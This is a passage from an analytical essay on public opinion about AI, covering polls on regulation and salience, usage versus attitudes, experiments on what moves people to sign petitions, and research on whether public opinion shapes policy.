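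The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, did ask about a trade-off, and a solid majority wanted the government to put safety and privacy rules first even if the United States then developed AI more slowly than countries such as China. Most voters therefore don't seem to consider rivalry with China a decisive reason to avoid restrictions, at least when a pollster states the trade-off in a single sentence and no politician argues the other side.

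Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more AI regulation in general, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator polls for progressive causes and publishes advice on how to argue for them, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Still, majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation.

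Support was even broader in a survey by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), who asked 2,980 people in October whether the government was doing too much or too little about AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that 76% said too little, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. This figure is ten points above Navigator's, perhaps because people can think the government is doing too little without having any idea what it should do.

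Agreement is much weaker on who should write the rules. No option won a majority when Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside both government and the industry got 48%, a new federal agency got 33%, and AI companies and an international organization got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of those listed.

### How the question changes the answer

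Pew and Ipsos both found that a majority views AI negatively, but by very different margins. The worried outnumber the excited by more than five to one in Pew's survey, compared with about four to three in the Ipsos poll.

The results seem to differ mainly because Pew offered a middle option, and 37% of people said they were equally concerned and excited. Ipsos made people choose between good and bad, and 99% did. The negative share is only five points higher in the Ipsos poll than in Pew's, but the positive share is 33 points higher. It looks as if most of Pew's middle group would call AI good if they had to choose. That is only a guess, because the two surveys questioned different people, months apart, and Pew asked about feelings toward AI in daily life while Ipsos asked about its effect on society.

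The choice of adjective matters as well. Navigator also offered a middle answer, but it asked whether people were more anxious or more hopeful. Forty percent were more anxious, 27% more hopeful and 26% equally both. The share giving the positive answer was three times that in Pew's survey. People can be hopeful about a technology without being excited about it, and "concerned" covers milder worries than "anxious" does.

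These differences affect what politicians can expect from voters. Someone in Pew's middle group might vote against a data center or for a candidate who promises an AI boom. On a ballot measure, people can only vote yes, vote no or leave the line blank, so which way the middle group leans could decide the result.

Survey results on extreme risks vary even more. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. In October, Ipsos asked whether there was a high risk of AI leading to human extinction, and 33% said yes. The same person could sincerely give both answers, since someone who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably be very concerned without calling the risk high. Roser reads the 73% as the share who believe that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which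 is reasonable if "could" covers small chances.

People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In a 2025 Ipsos poll about products and services that use AI, 42% of Americans said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 41% said the reverse. In Pew's survey that year, worried people outnumbered excited ones five to one. The research firm Second Raven tried to find out why the results differed in *What Do People Really Think About AI*. It put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing.

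Most respondents were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, while others had in mind search engines, fitness trackers or medical software. Whether they thought about their own lives or about society mattered more. Among people who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of respondents considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Among them, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed.

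Second Raven concludes that opinion will turn against AI as more people think about its effects on society, but the data do not establish this. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to mention society, in which case getting an enthusiast to think about society would do little to change their opinion. The sample matched census figures but was not necessarily random.

The October Ipsos poll allows a better comparison because it asked the same people both questions. Fifty percent said AI was good for them personally, and 42% said it was good for society. That difference is only eight points, so most of the gap that Second Raven found probably comes from differences between the two groups of people. Answers to the personal question also split by party, with 57% of Republicans saying AI was good for them and 55% of Democrats saying it was bad for them.

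### How much weight voters give AI

Gallup measures salience by asking Americans an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the autumn of 2026, 1% of respondents in its *Most Important Problem* series named computers and technology, up from fewer than 0.5% who named technology two years earlier. The issue was still near the bottom of the list.

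Navigator Research asks people to pick five priorities for the president and Congress from a list. The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase of any issue over the year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but about twice as many people picked health care (41%) or jobs (44%), and 61% picked the cost of living.

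The two results are consistent, because someone who considers AI the country's fourth most important problem counts in Navigator's figure but normally not in Gallup's. Gallup's question is closer to what decides a vote for governor or senator, and its result almost exactly matches the post-election finding that AI drove 1% of votes. Navigator's question better indicates whether a legislator would get any credit for working on an AI bill.

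Ten points of the 14-point rise in Navigator's figure came between August and October, when the intrusions by AI agents occurred and industry leaders called for a slower pace. Concern that rises with news coverage can fade when the coverage does, so surveys from early 2027 will be more informative than those taken just before the election.

A simple example shows why broad support for regulation might do little for a politician. Take 1,000 voters who divide as in Navigator's poll, so that 660 want more regulation, 120 want less, and 220 want no change or are unsure. Suppose that 2% of the 660 would switch their vote over it, and 10% of the 120 would. (These two percentages are invented.)

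- More regulation: 660 × 0.02 = 13.2 votes
- Less regulation: 120 × 0.10 = 12 votes

A candidate who supports regulation gains about 13 votes and loses 12, a net gain of about one vote, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than five to one in the poll. Gains and losses would be equal if opponents were 660 ÷ 120 = 5.5 times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue.

The result depends heavily on how many supporters vote on AI. If 4% of them did instead of 2%, the candidate would gain 26 votes and lose 12, for a net gain of 14 in every 1,000, enough to decide a close race. If only 1% did, the candidate would have a net loss of about five votes. Ordinary polls about how people would vote in an election months away can't reliably distinguish 1% from 4%, so two campaign managers could read the same poll and reasonably give opposite advice.

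The example is probably generous to the opponents of regulation. It assumes that they care five times as much, but in the Ipsos poll the people with the strongest feelings were overwhelmingly negative about AI. Few ordinary voters seem likely to punish a candidate for regulating chatbots. Companies and investors might, by spending money against the candidate. An attack ad paid for by an AI super PAC can be about immigration or taxes, so it can sway voters who have no opinion on AI.

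### What people's use of AI reveals

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, thinks polls give the wrong impression. StationLM's *The a16z Show* reproduces his remarks on the firm's podcast. If you ask American voters about AI, he said, "they're all in a total panic", and he contrasted this with their "revealed preferences", meaning what their choices suggest they want. He also pointed to the revenue of AI companies, which he called "actual demand translated through to dollars showing up in bank accounts".

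The reasoning is that people who really believed AI was harmful would avoid it, but they are adopting it. If so, they either don't mean what they tell pollsters or don't feel it strongly enough to worry developers or politicians.

Use is widespread but mostly light. Weinberg's *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* collects several measures of how often Americans use AI chat tools. Microsoft, which estimates use from its own software, found that a little over 30% of working-age Americans spent at least 90 minutes a month (three minutes a day) on AI services, up three points since the end of 2025. In a Searchlight Institute survey, 30% used AI tools at least a few times a month, 29% used them once a month or less, and the rest had never tried them. The research firm Datos found that 62% of desktop computers were not used to visit an AI tool in June 2025, while 21% were used to visit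 one ten times or more.

Weinberg sums this up as roughly a third of Americans using AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never. The Datos figures leave out phones, and survey results depend on people's memory and the wording of the questions. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that even asking about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week" may affect what people report. But the measures agree fairly well despite coming from different kinds of data.

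Weinberg, who works at the search company DuckDuckGo, uses Andreessen's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If people's choices show what they want, then the large group who have tried AI but seldom go back to it must not want it very much, or must have worries that outweigh its value. This overstates the case, because someone who rarely opens a chatbot may have nothing to ask it. DuckDuckGo also has its own commercial interest, since it sells a private chatbot and lets users switch AI features off.

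People also seem to choose where they use AI. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 8% of adults were using chatbots for that purpose. AP-NORC asked a broader question and found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. People use the same tools to draft emails, often for free, so price cannot explain why fewer use them for election questions.

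The evidence is weaker for the other half of Andreessen's argument, that people who dislike AI would avoid it. In Gallup's surveys of Generation Z (people in their teens and twenties), the share who used AI at least rarely went from 79% in 2025 to 81% in 2026, while the share who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31%. Since only 19% never use AI, at least 12% of the group must both use it and feel angry about it. The overlap is probably larger, because the 12% figure assumes that every non-user is angry.

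In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, half of college graduates used AI tools regularly, and graduates were also the group most worried that AI would take their jobs (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*).

People can use AI and want stricter rules for it without contradicting themselves. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot finds it worth the price, given that it already exists and everyone else can use it too. That choice doesn't show whether they would rather live under stricter rules, because no individual gets to make that decision. A translator who fears that AI will ruin the profession wouldn't save anyone's job by refusing to use it, and would fall behind colleagues who work faster. Some people have even less choice because their employer tells them to use it.

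People also want rules for things they like. Most drivers don't want to abolish speed limits, and patients who take a medicine every day have the most reason to want its factory inspected. Regular users of AI give it more of their private information and rely on it for more of their work, so they would benefit most from rules that made it safer.

Heavy users do in fact want regulation. In the Millman report on the USC survey, the share who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI varied with use as follows:

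| How often people used AI | Too little regulation |
|---|---|
| Daily | 73% |
| Weekly | 77% |
| Monthly | 78% |
| Less often | 84% |
| Never | 76% |

Demand for regulation is only three points lower among daily AI users than among people who never use AI. It is highest among people who use AI very occasionally. Weinberg suspects that some of them tried it, disliked it and held back from using it more. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users favored more regulation, four points below the public as a whole. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

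People who use AI more tend to feel more positive about it. In Navigator's survey, frequent users were more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%, while people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, by 58% to 11%. This somewhat supports Andreessen, although the explanation may be either that using AI wins people over or that people who already like it use it more. The Generation Z figures suggest that getting people to use AI does not reliably make them like it.

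Andreessen's argument works better as a claim about sales than about politics. People who tell pollsters that AI is bad for society mostly don't boycott it, so a developer need not expect disapproval alone to cut its revenue. But they can keep paying for a chatbot and still vote for a candidate who promises to regulate AI. Votes reveal preferences as much as ChatGPT use does, and voters decided 40 of 41 local ballot contests against data centers.

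### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, which included 28,333 people outside the United States interviewed by phone, face to face or through a probability-based online panel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The worried outnumbered the excited by about two to one, compared with five to one in the United States that year.

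About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted. Low concern does not imply enthusiasm, because Pew's question included its usual middle option.

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found clearer approval in some of them. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report that views were most negative in the United States and Canada and favorable in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil. Yet Pew had put Brazil among the most worried countries a year earlier. Opinion there may have changed, but differences in the questions or samples seem a more likely explanation. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, which reaches people without internet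 access.

Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years encourages people to name things that do not trouble them yet, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote now. It is also hard to compare with the American figures on salience, which seem much lower.

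Fear for jobs is more widespread than general worry. Pew's 2026 survey covered 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and inequality, and growing concern about AI in some places. The United States was the third most pessimistic about jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

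*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. Workers in rich countries may have more office jobs to lose, or less reason to hope that a new technology will improve their lives. Within countries, however, highly educated people were more likely than others to be excited about AI in the 2025 survey, so wealth and schooling do not simply make people more worried.

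Hostility is strongest in the United States, where most of the largest Western AI developers have their headquarters. Developers can sell to friendlier publics in India or Nigeria, but those customers cannot vote on American laws or county zoning. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries did not include China, the industry's main rival, so it does not allow that comparison.

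## Experiments on what turns worry into political action

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but very few base their vote on it. A campaign might change that by giving worried people a reason to act, or campaigners might find this worry hard to use. Ordinary polls can't show which is true. People who have heard a politician attack AI may be more willing to act than people who haven't, but perhaps they listened because they were already angry.

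Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages. With enough participants, the groups start out similar in age, wealth, partisanship and worry, as well as in traits nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message must have caused the difference. But the result applies only to that message, that outcome and the people who took part, and only for as long as the effect lasts.

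### A politician's statement and a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. About 3,300 of them read no political message, and the rest read one of three short statements by an invented politician.

The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue the survey.

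Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on a public website. Each petition matched one of the three statements.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
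| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people want more from politicians but did not make them more willing to sign something. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign.

Battiston and colleagues summarize this as evidence that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. That is too broad, because the pessimistic statement most resembles an anti-AI campaign speech, and it had no significant effect on willingness to sign. A safer conclusion is that no statement detectably increased willingness to sign. The margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 2.5 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a real increase of one or two points, which is larger than the margin in a close election.

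The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Before presenting the statements, the researchers asked everyone to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had given pessimistic answers. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among those who had given optimistic ones.

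The fall in willingness to sign came from people with no clear opinion beforehand. That makes some sense, since someone who doesn't know what AI will do to jobs and then reads that it could go either way has little reason to sign.

The pessimistic statement also did little to increase support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. Apparently, raising the subject was enough. The content of the statement did matter for a tax on firms that use robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favored significantly more than readers of the optimistic one. A politician campaigning for a specific law should therefore expect a gloomy speech to help less than the 6.7-point figure suggests.

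Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had said so little about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters, and these messages pulled people toward the middle. But the experiment tested voters, not politicians, so it can't rule out that parties stayed quiet because they feared the industry's money.

### From willing to signing

Across all groups, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition. About 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

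Part of this gap comes from the design. The link to the petition appeared only on the last screen, because the polling company would not let the researchers put it next to the question. Signing also meant leaving the survey for a public website, though the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers would not worry about being identified. More of the people who agreed to sign would probably have done so if the link had appeared right away, but its placement is very unlikely to be the only reason that 13 in 14 of them did not.

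The people who actually signed were mostly moderates, with 52% choosing the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Among people who had read no statement, about 36% of those willing to sign a petition chose the balanced one and about 27% the optimistic one. Reading the statements made the balanced petition relatively more popular, but that explains only a small part of the difference. People who wanted politicians to promote AI seem to have been the least likely to follow through, which is bad news for companies hoping that satisfied users will defend them.

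The researchers could not match signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so their results on mobilization concern only what people said they would do. A statement might reduce the number who say they will sign without changing the number who sign, if it deters only people who would never have followed through. This is quite possible, because so few people followed through.

Battiston and colleagues point out that 3%, scaled up to the whole population, would mean 6.8 million American signatures. But the participants had just completed a survey about AI and had a link in front of them, while a real campaign must first get people's attention.

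The effects on policy preferences had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. About half of these participants said they had become politically active on automation and AI or would in future, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues. Such conversations may matter over time, but legislators would not notice them.

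In a trial dated March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, gave 3,467 British adults material to read about different harms from AI. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation, over eight times the share in the earlier experiment.

The two trials differ too much for this to be read as an eightfold rise in anger. They took place in different countries. The British participants were offered a petition for regulation instead of a choice among three positions, and they had read about harms, while the earlier participants had read a politician's promises. A promise to protect workers may even make a petition seem less necessary, because someone already appears to be dealing with the problem. Either experiment could be a good guide to what happens under its own conditions, so a campaign that makes signing easy and describes a specific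 harm should expect more than 3%.

### Which harms move people

Social Change Lab also compared the harms on an index of willingness to act, where environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores rank the topics and are not percentages of people who acted.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is weaker evidence than the ranking because the researchers assigned the reading material at random but could not assign the anger. People prone to political action may also be quicker to get angry.

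*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result about extinction from a smaller message test. Among 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly argues for mobilizing the public through everyday concerns, so they had some stake in the result. However, extinction also came last in the British trial.

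Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers who knew about Hiroshima, many of whom remembered the Second World War.

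If that reply is correct, extinction may be a weak message only while AI has caused no disaster that people can picture.

Jobs ranked near the top in one test and in the middle in the other. The difference may come from the participants or the wording, or people may worry about job losses without seeing what they could do about them. People can petition for a data center to use less water, but it is less clear what a petition could do for an accountant whose firm has stopped hiring. Politicians who base their message on the public's biggest worries could therefore choose one that moves few people to act.

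In experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk from AI increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. So campaigners who insist on discussing extinction may waste some effort, but they probably do not undermine those who talk about harms to jobs or children.

Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a communications firm's message tests, described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included an emergency "kill switch" and letting states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.

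The firm had tried to make people worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not, so warnings from executives could make AI a more partisan issue while adding little support for policies that both sides already accept.

### Robots and foreign factories

Politicians have won votes for decades by attacking offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad. Technology also eliminates jobs, so several researchers have tested whether the same appeal works against technology.

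In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from speeches in which candidates promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in consumer demand. Some versions added populist rhetoric, some added both populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric, and some added neither.

People were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from offshoring or changing consumer demand, even though no one is to blame for changing demand. But every style of message appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. A candidate who promises protection from AI may therefore have a smaller audience than one who attacks offshoring, at least until more workers feel vulnerable.

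In an American experiment reported in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked 3,500 people to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. Depending on the version, the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. Demand for political leaders to prevent the layoffs was 14 percentage points higher when the company was moving production abroad than when it was going bankrupt, and 9 points higher when it was replacing workers with technology.

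So people see technological change as something politicians can act on. But offshoring also made them somewhat more favorable to leaders who would use force or disregard the rules, while technological change did not. One explanation Baccini and colleagues consider is that offshoring benefits foreign workers, an identifiable group of outsiders whom a politician can blame.

AI companies run by famous billionaires might fill that role. But in the three-country experiment, the pessimistic politician blamed "tech tycoons" and readers became no more willing to sign a petition. Perhaps a real politician who named a real company would persuade more people to act.

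In an earlier experiment, Ladreit (2022, *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*) found that giving Americans a story about automation had no effect even on their support for government intervention. Participants did not consider automation especially unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Baccini and colleagues asked people about preventing the layoffs they had just imagined, and compared layoffs caused by technology with layoffs caused by bankruptcy. Ladreit looked at support for public policies more generally. People can more easily agree that a politician should save 1,000 local jobs than change their view of what government is for. In the three-country experiment, where the statement did increase demand for intervention, a politician had also just told people that intervention was possible.

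The timing of Baccini and colleagues' survey also matters, because it ended in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. At that time, "new technology replacing human workers" would have made many people think of factory robots. Office workers now have more reason to think the phrase applies to them.

Even so, the workers whose jobs AI affects most may not lead a backlash. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI tended to expect better earnings. They also tended to be less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. If they are wrong about their earnings, their politics could change quickly.

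For now, people seem to worry more about the country's jobs than about their own. None of the statements in the three-country experiment significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

### Beliefs about who will lose

A survey of Americans and Canadians gives the strongest argument that politicians could still turn these worries into votes. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked 6,056 people in November 2023 what would happen when a company adopted generative AI. The questions covered profits, demand for the company's products, quality, prices, workers' skills, inequality, wages and hiring. A statistical method then sorted people with similar patterns of answers into four groups:

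- **Substituters (37.5%)** expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce wages and hiring, and give consumers worse products at higher prices. Only companies would benefit.
- **Complementers (33.5%)** expected AI to improve workers' skills and companies' products, though they tended to think that prices would rise and hiring would fall.
- **Uncertains (17%)** mostly answered that they did not know.
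- **Skeptics (12%)** expected AI to make little difference.

Substituters were more likely than Complementers to favor taxing and regulating AI and to favor reducing immigration, especially by low-skilled workers. Complementers leaned toward education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could exploit these divisions and cause a populist backlash.

The preference for less immigration suggests that fear of AI could cause a great deal of political anger that never reaches AI developers, because politicians direct it at immigrants. Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook this possibility. Something similar happened in earlier waves of automation, when populist parties blamed trade and migration for job losses that technology had caused.

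This evidence is correlational. People may adopt a view of AI because they already distrust business or support a particular party. The survey compared beliefs about generative AI with Americans' votes in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so those beliefs cannot have caused those votes. The survey did include a small experiment, in which a random subset of participants learned how AI might benefit different types of workers. This information made little difference to what they expected AI to do, which suggests that a reassuring advertisement might not have much effect.

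The link between party and views on AI may already be out of date. In the 2023 survey, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump and less likely to have voted for Joe Biden. By 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. Both findings could still be true, because general concern about AI is different from a belief about wages and prices. But a strategist who used the 2023 survey to find anti-AI voters might now look in the wrong party.

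### Whether the findings still held in late 2026

By the end of 2026, more Americans considered AI a priority for the government. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in September.

The demand for government action has lasted. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The researchers varied the features of each proposal at random to measure how much each feature affected people's choices. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, but by only about a quarter as much.

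The preference for safety was strong in the United States, Britain and Germany and weaker in India. In China the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Left-right ideology did not affect these choices, so a politician of either party could promise safety without much risk. But choosing a proposal in a survey takes little effort, and the result does not show that anyone would act on this preference.

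The reduced willingness to sign petitions is the 2024 finding most likely to have changed. It appeared among people without clear opinions, and there are probably fewer of them after two more years of news about AI. People with firmer opinions might also respond differently to a speech. Only repeating the experiment could show whether a pessimistic message now mobilizes them.

The gap between what people say and what they do is more likely to have survived, because it does not depend on anything particular to AI. Claims about voting that rest on what people tell researchers therefore deserve caution. According to *UK Compass*, a report on a survey of 2,774 British adults, views of AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote", but people who say this may mean it and still vote on other issues.

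The effect of a single survey message could also overstate or understate the effect of a campaign. Survey participants have to read the message, while most voters ignore most political advertising. But a campaign can repeat its message for months, and friends or local organizers can ask people to come to a meeting. The experiments also leave out the loyalty and hostility that a real politician would provoke, because an invented one has no record or party.

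In its request for funding, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab warned that one way its project could fail is that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilize people outside it. Climate campaigners have had some success testing real advertisements instead. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a Facebook test in which images of climate damage worked better than images of protest, though the response varied from city to city. A similar test of AI messages would at least show which ones people notice when they aren't being paid to read them.

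In a campaign, voters also hear opposing arguments. Of the three statements in the 2024 experiment, the balanced one came closest to presenting both sides, and it reduced willingness to sign the most. If that carries over to campaigns, AI companies might only have to persuade voters that the issue is complicated, rather than that AI is good.

That defense should work best against actions that take some effort to start, such as signing a petition or attending a hearing. It would help less against a ballot measure, which takes voters almost no extra effort. The one-in-14 figure for petitions therefore doesn't predict how many worried people would vote against a data center.

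## Statistical studies of whether public opinion changes policy

Politicians may give worried people what they want even if few of them sign petitions or attend meetings. Legislators read polls, want to keep their seats and often share their voters' opinions. Political scientists have looked for this effect across many hundreds of policies, and their results suggest how much government usually does for a popular cause.

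### Measuring responsiveness

The most common method compares opinion in each state or congressional district with its representatives' votes. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, notes that such studies typically find strong correlations. Other researchers follow an issue over time, checking, for example, whether spending on space exploration falls when the public loses interest in it. Still others collect many proposals, record how many people supported each, and see which became law.

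Policy can respond to opinion and still go against the majority. Suppose a proposal with 40% support has a 20% chance of becoming law, and one with 60% support has a 40% chance. Policy is responsive, because the extra support doubles the chance of success, but the proposal that most people favor still fails 60% of the time. Political scientists call a match between policy and majority opinion "congruence."

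They often write the relationship as an equation:

P = a + B × P* + e

P* is the policy that the average citizen prefers, P is the government's actual policy, and e is everything else that affects policy. Policy is responsive if B is greater than zero. Perfect congruence would require B to equal 1 and both a and e to equal zero, which never happens in practice.

A correlation between opinion and policy is hard to interpret because politicians shape opinion. If a president argues against regulating AI and persuades supporters, policy will match the supporters' views, but only because they adopted the president's. Events can also change opinion and policy at once. A serious accident might frighten both voters and legislators, and legislators might then act without considering public opinion. Researchers can't randomly assign opinions to a country, but they can check whether opinion changed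 before policy did. This helps with the first problem but not much with the second.

The choice of issues can also affect a study's results, since pollsters mostly ask about things people are already arguing about. *Democracy's Denominator* instead drew hundreds of issues from the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them. Studies that start from poll questions may therefore make government look more responsive than it is. This is less of a concern for AI, which pollsters now ask about often.

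### How often the public gets its way

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion often caused policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that all of American politics works this way.

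*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) reports that statistical studies of opinion and policy found the two moving together about two-thirds of the time. Chance alone would produce a match half the time, so two-thirds is less impressive than it sounds. The same rate would result if a third of policy changes followed opinion and the rest went either way at random.

Recent results show similar agreement with public opinion for votes, but lower agreement for policy. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, but cites several studies in which specific policies matched majority opinion only about half the time. One likely reason is that many popular proposals never reach a vote, and a bill that passes one chamber can fail in the other.

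In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips measured this shortfall in the American states and called it a "democratic deficit." They found that policy was more responsive to opinion, and more often matched it, on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up with newer data, found that the deficit persisted, with some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration issues. States were more likely to align a policy with opinion when the majority was large. This matters for AI because states write most American AI law.

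The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research in 2003 and found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy. The effect was stronger on issues the public considered important, and it remained strong after researchers accounted for political organizations and elites. Burstein cautioned that these findings might not generalize very far.

### Average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups

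Gilens and Page disagree with Burstein about elites and organized interests. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side. They then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

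Taken alone, average citizens' support predicted policy change quite well. But it had almost no effect once the model also included affluent citizens and interest groups:

| Whose support changed | From | To | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | A small minority | A large majority | About 30% either way |
| Affluent citizens | 20% in favor | 80% in favor | From 18% to 45% |
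| Interest groups | Five strongly opposed, none in favor | Strongly in favor | From 16% to 47% |

Journalists took this as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page did not call it one. If the result is right, public opinion on AI matters only when affluent people or organized groups happen to share it.

The main objection is that average and affluent citizens usually want the same thing. Their support for the proposals had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the surveys. When two groups agree this often, researchers have to estimate each group's separate influence from the few cases where they differ.

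Bashir (2015) tested how far the method could err by running it on artificial data in which average citizens did have influence. When their true effect was slightly more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. Bashir also examined the original data without a complicated model. Proposals that at least 80% of median-income Americans supported became policy 47% of the time, compared with 52% for proposals with the same support among the affluent. When the two groups disagreed, they got their way about equally often.

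Peter Enns, a political scientist, has raised a different problem with Gilens's earlier work, which looked separately at issues on which income groups disagreed. In an exchange that Gelman (2026) published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?*, Enns argues that this restriction produced a misleading pattern known as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the whole of the data disappears or reverses in part of it. A reader's comment there contains a simple example. Imagine four proposals and a government that gives poor and rich citizens equal weight:

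| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four proposals, the chance of adoption rises with support among the poor. But between proposals 2 and 3, where the groups disagree, support among the poor rises from 30% to 70% while the chance of adoption stays at 50%. Judging by these two alone, the government seems to ignore the poor and, by the same reasoning, the rich.

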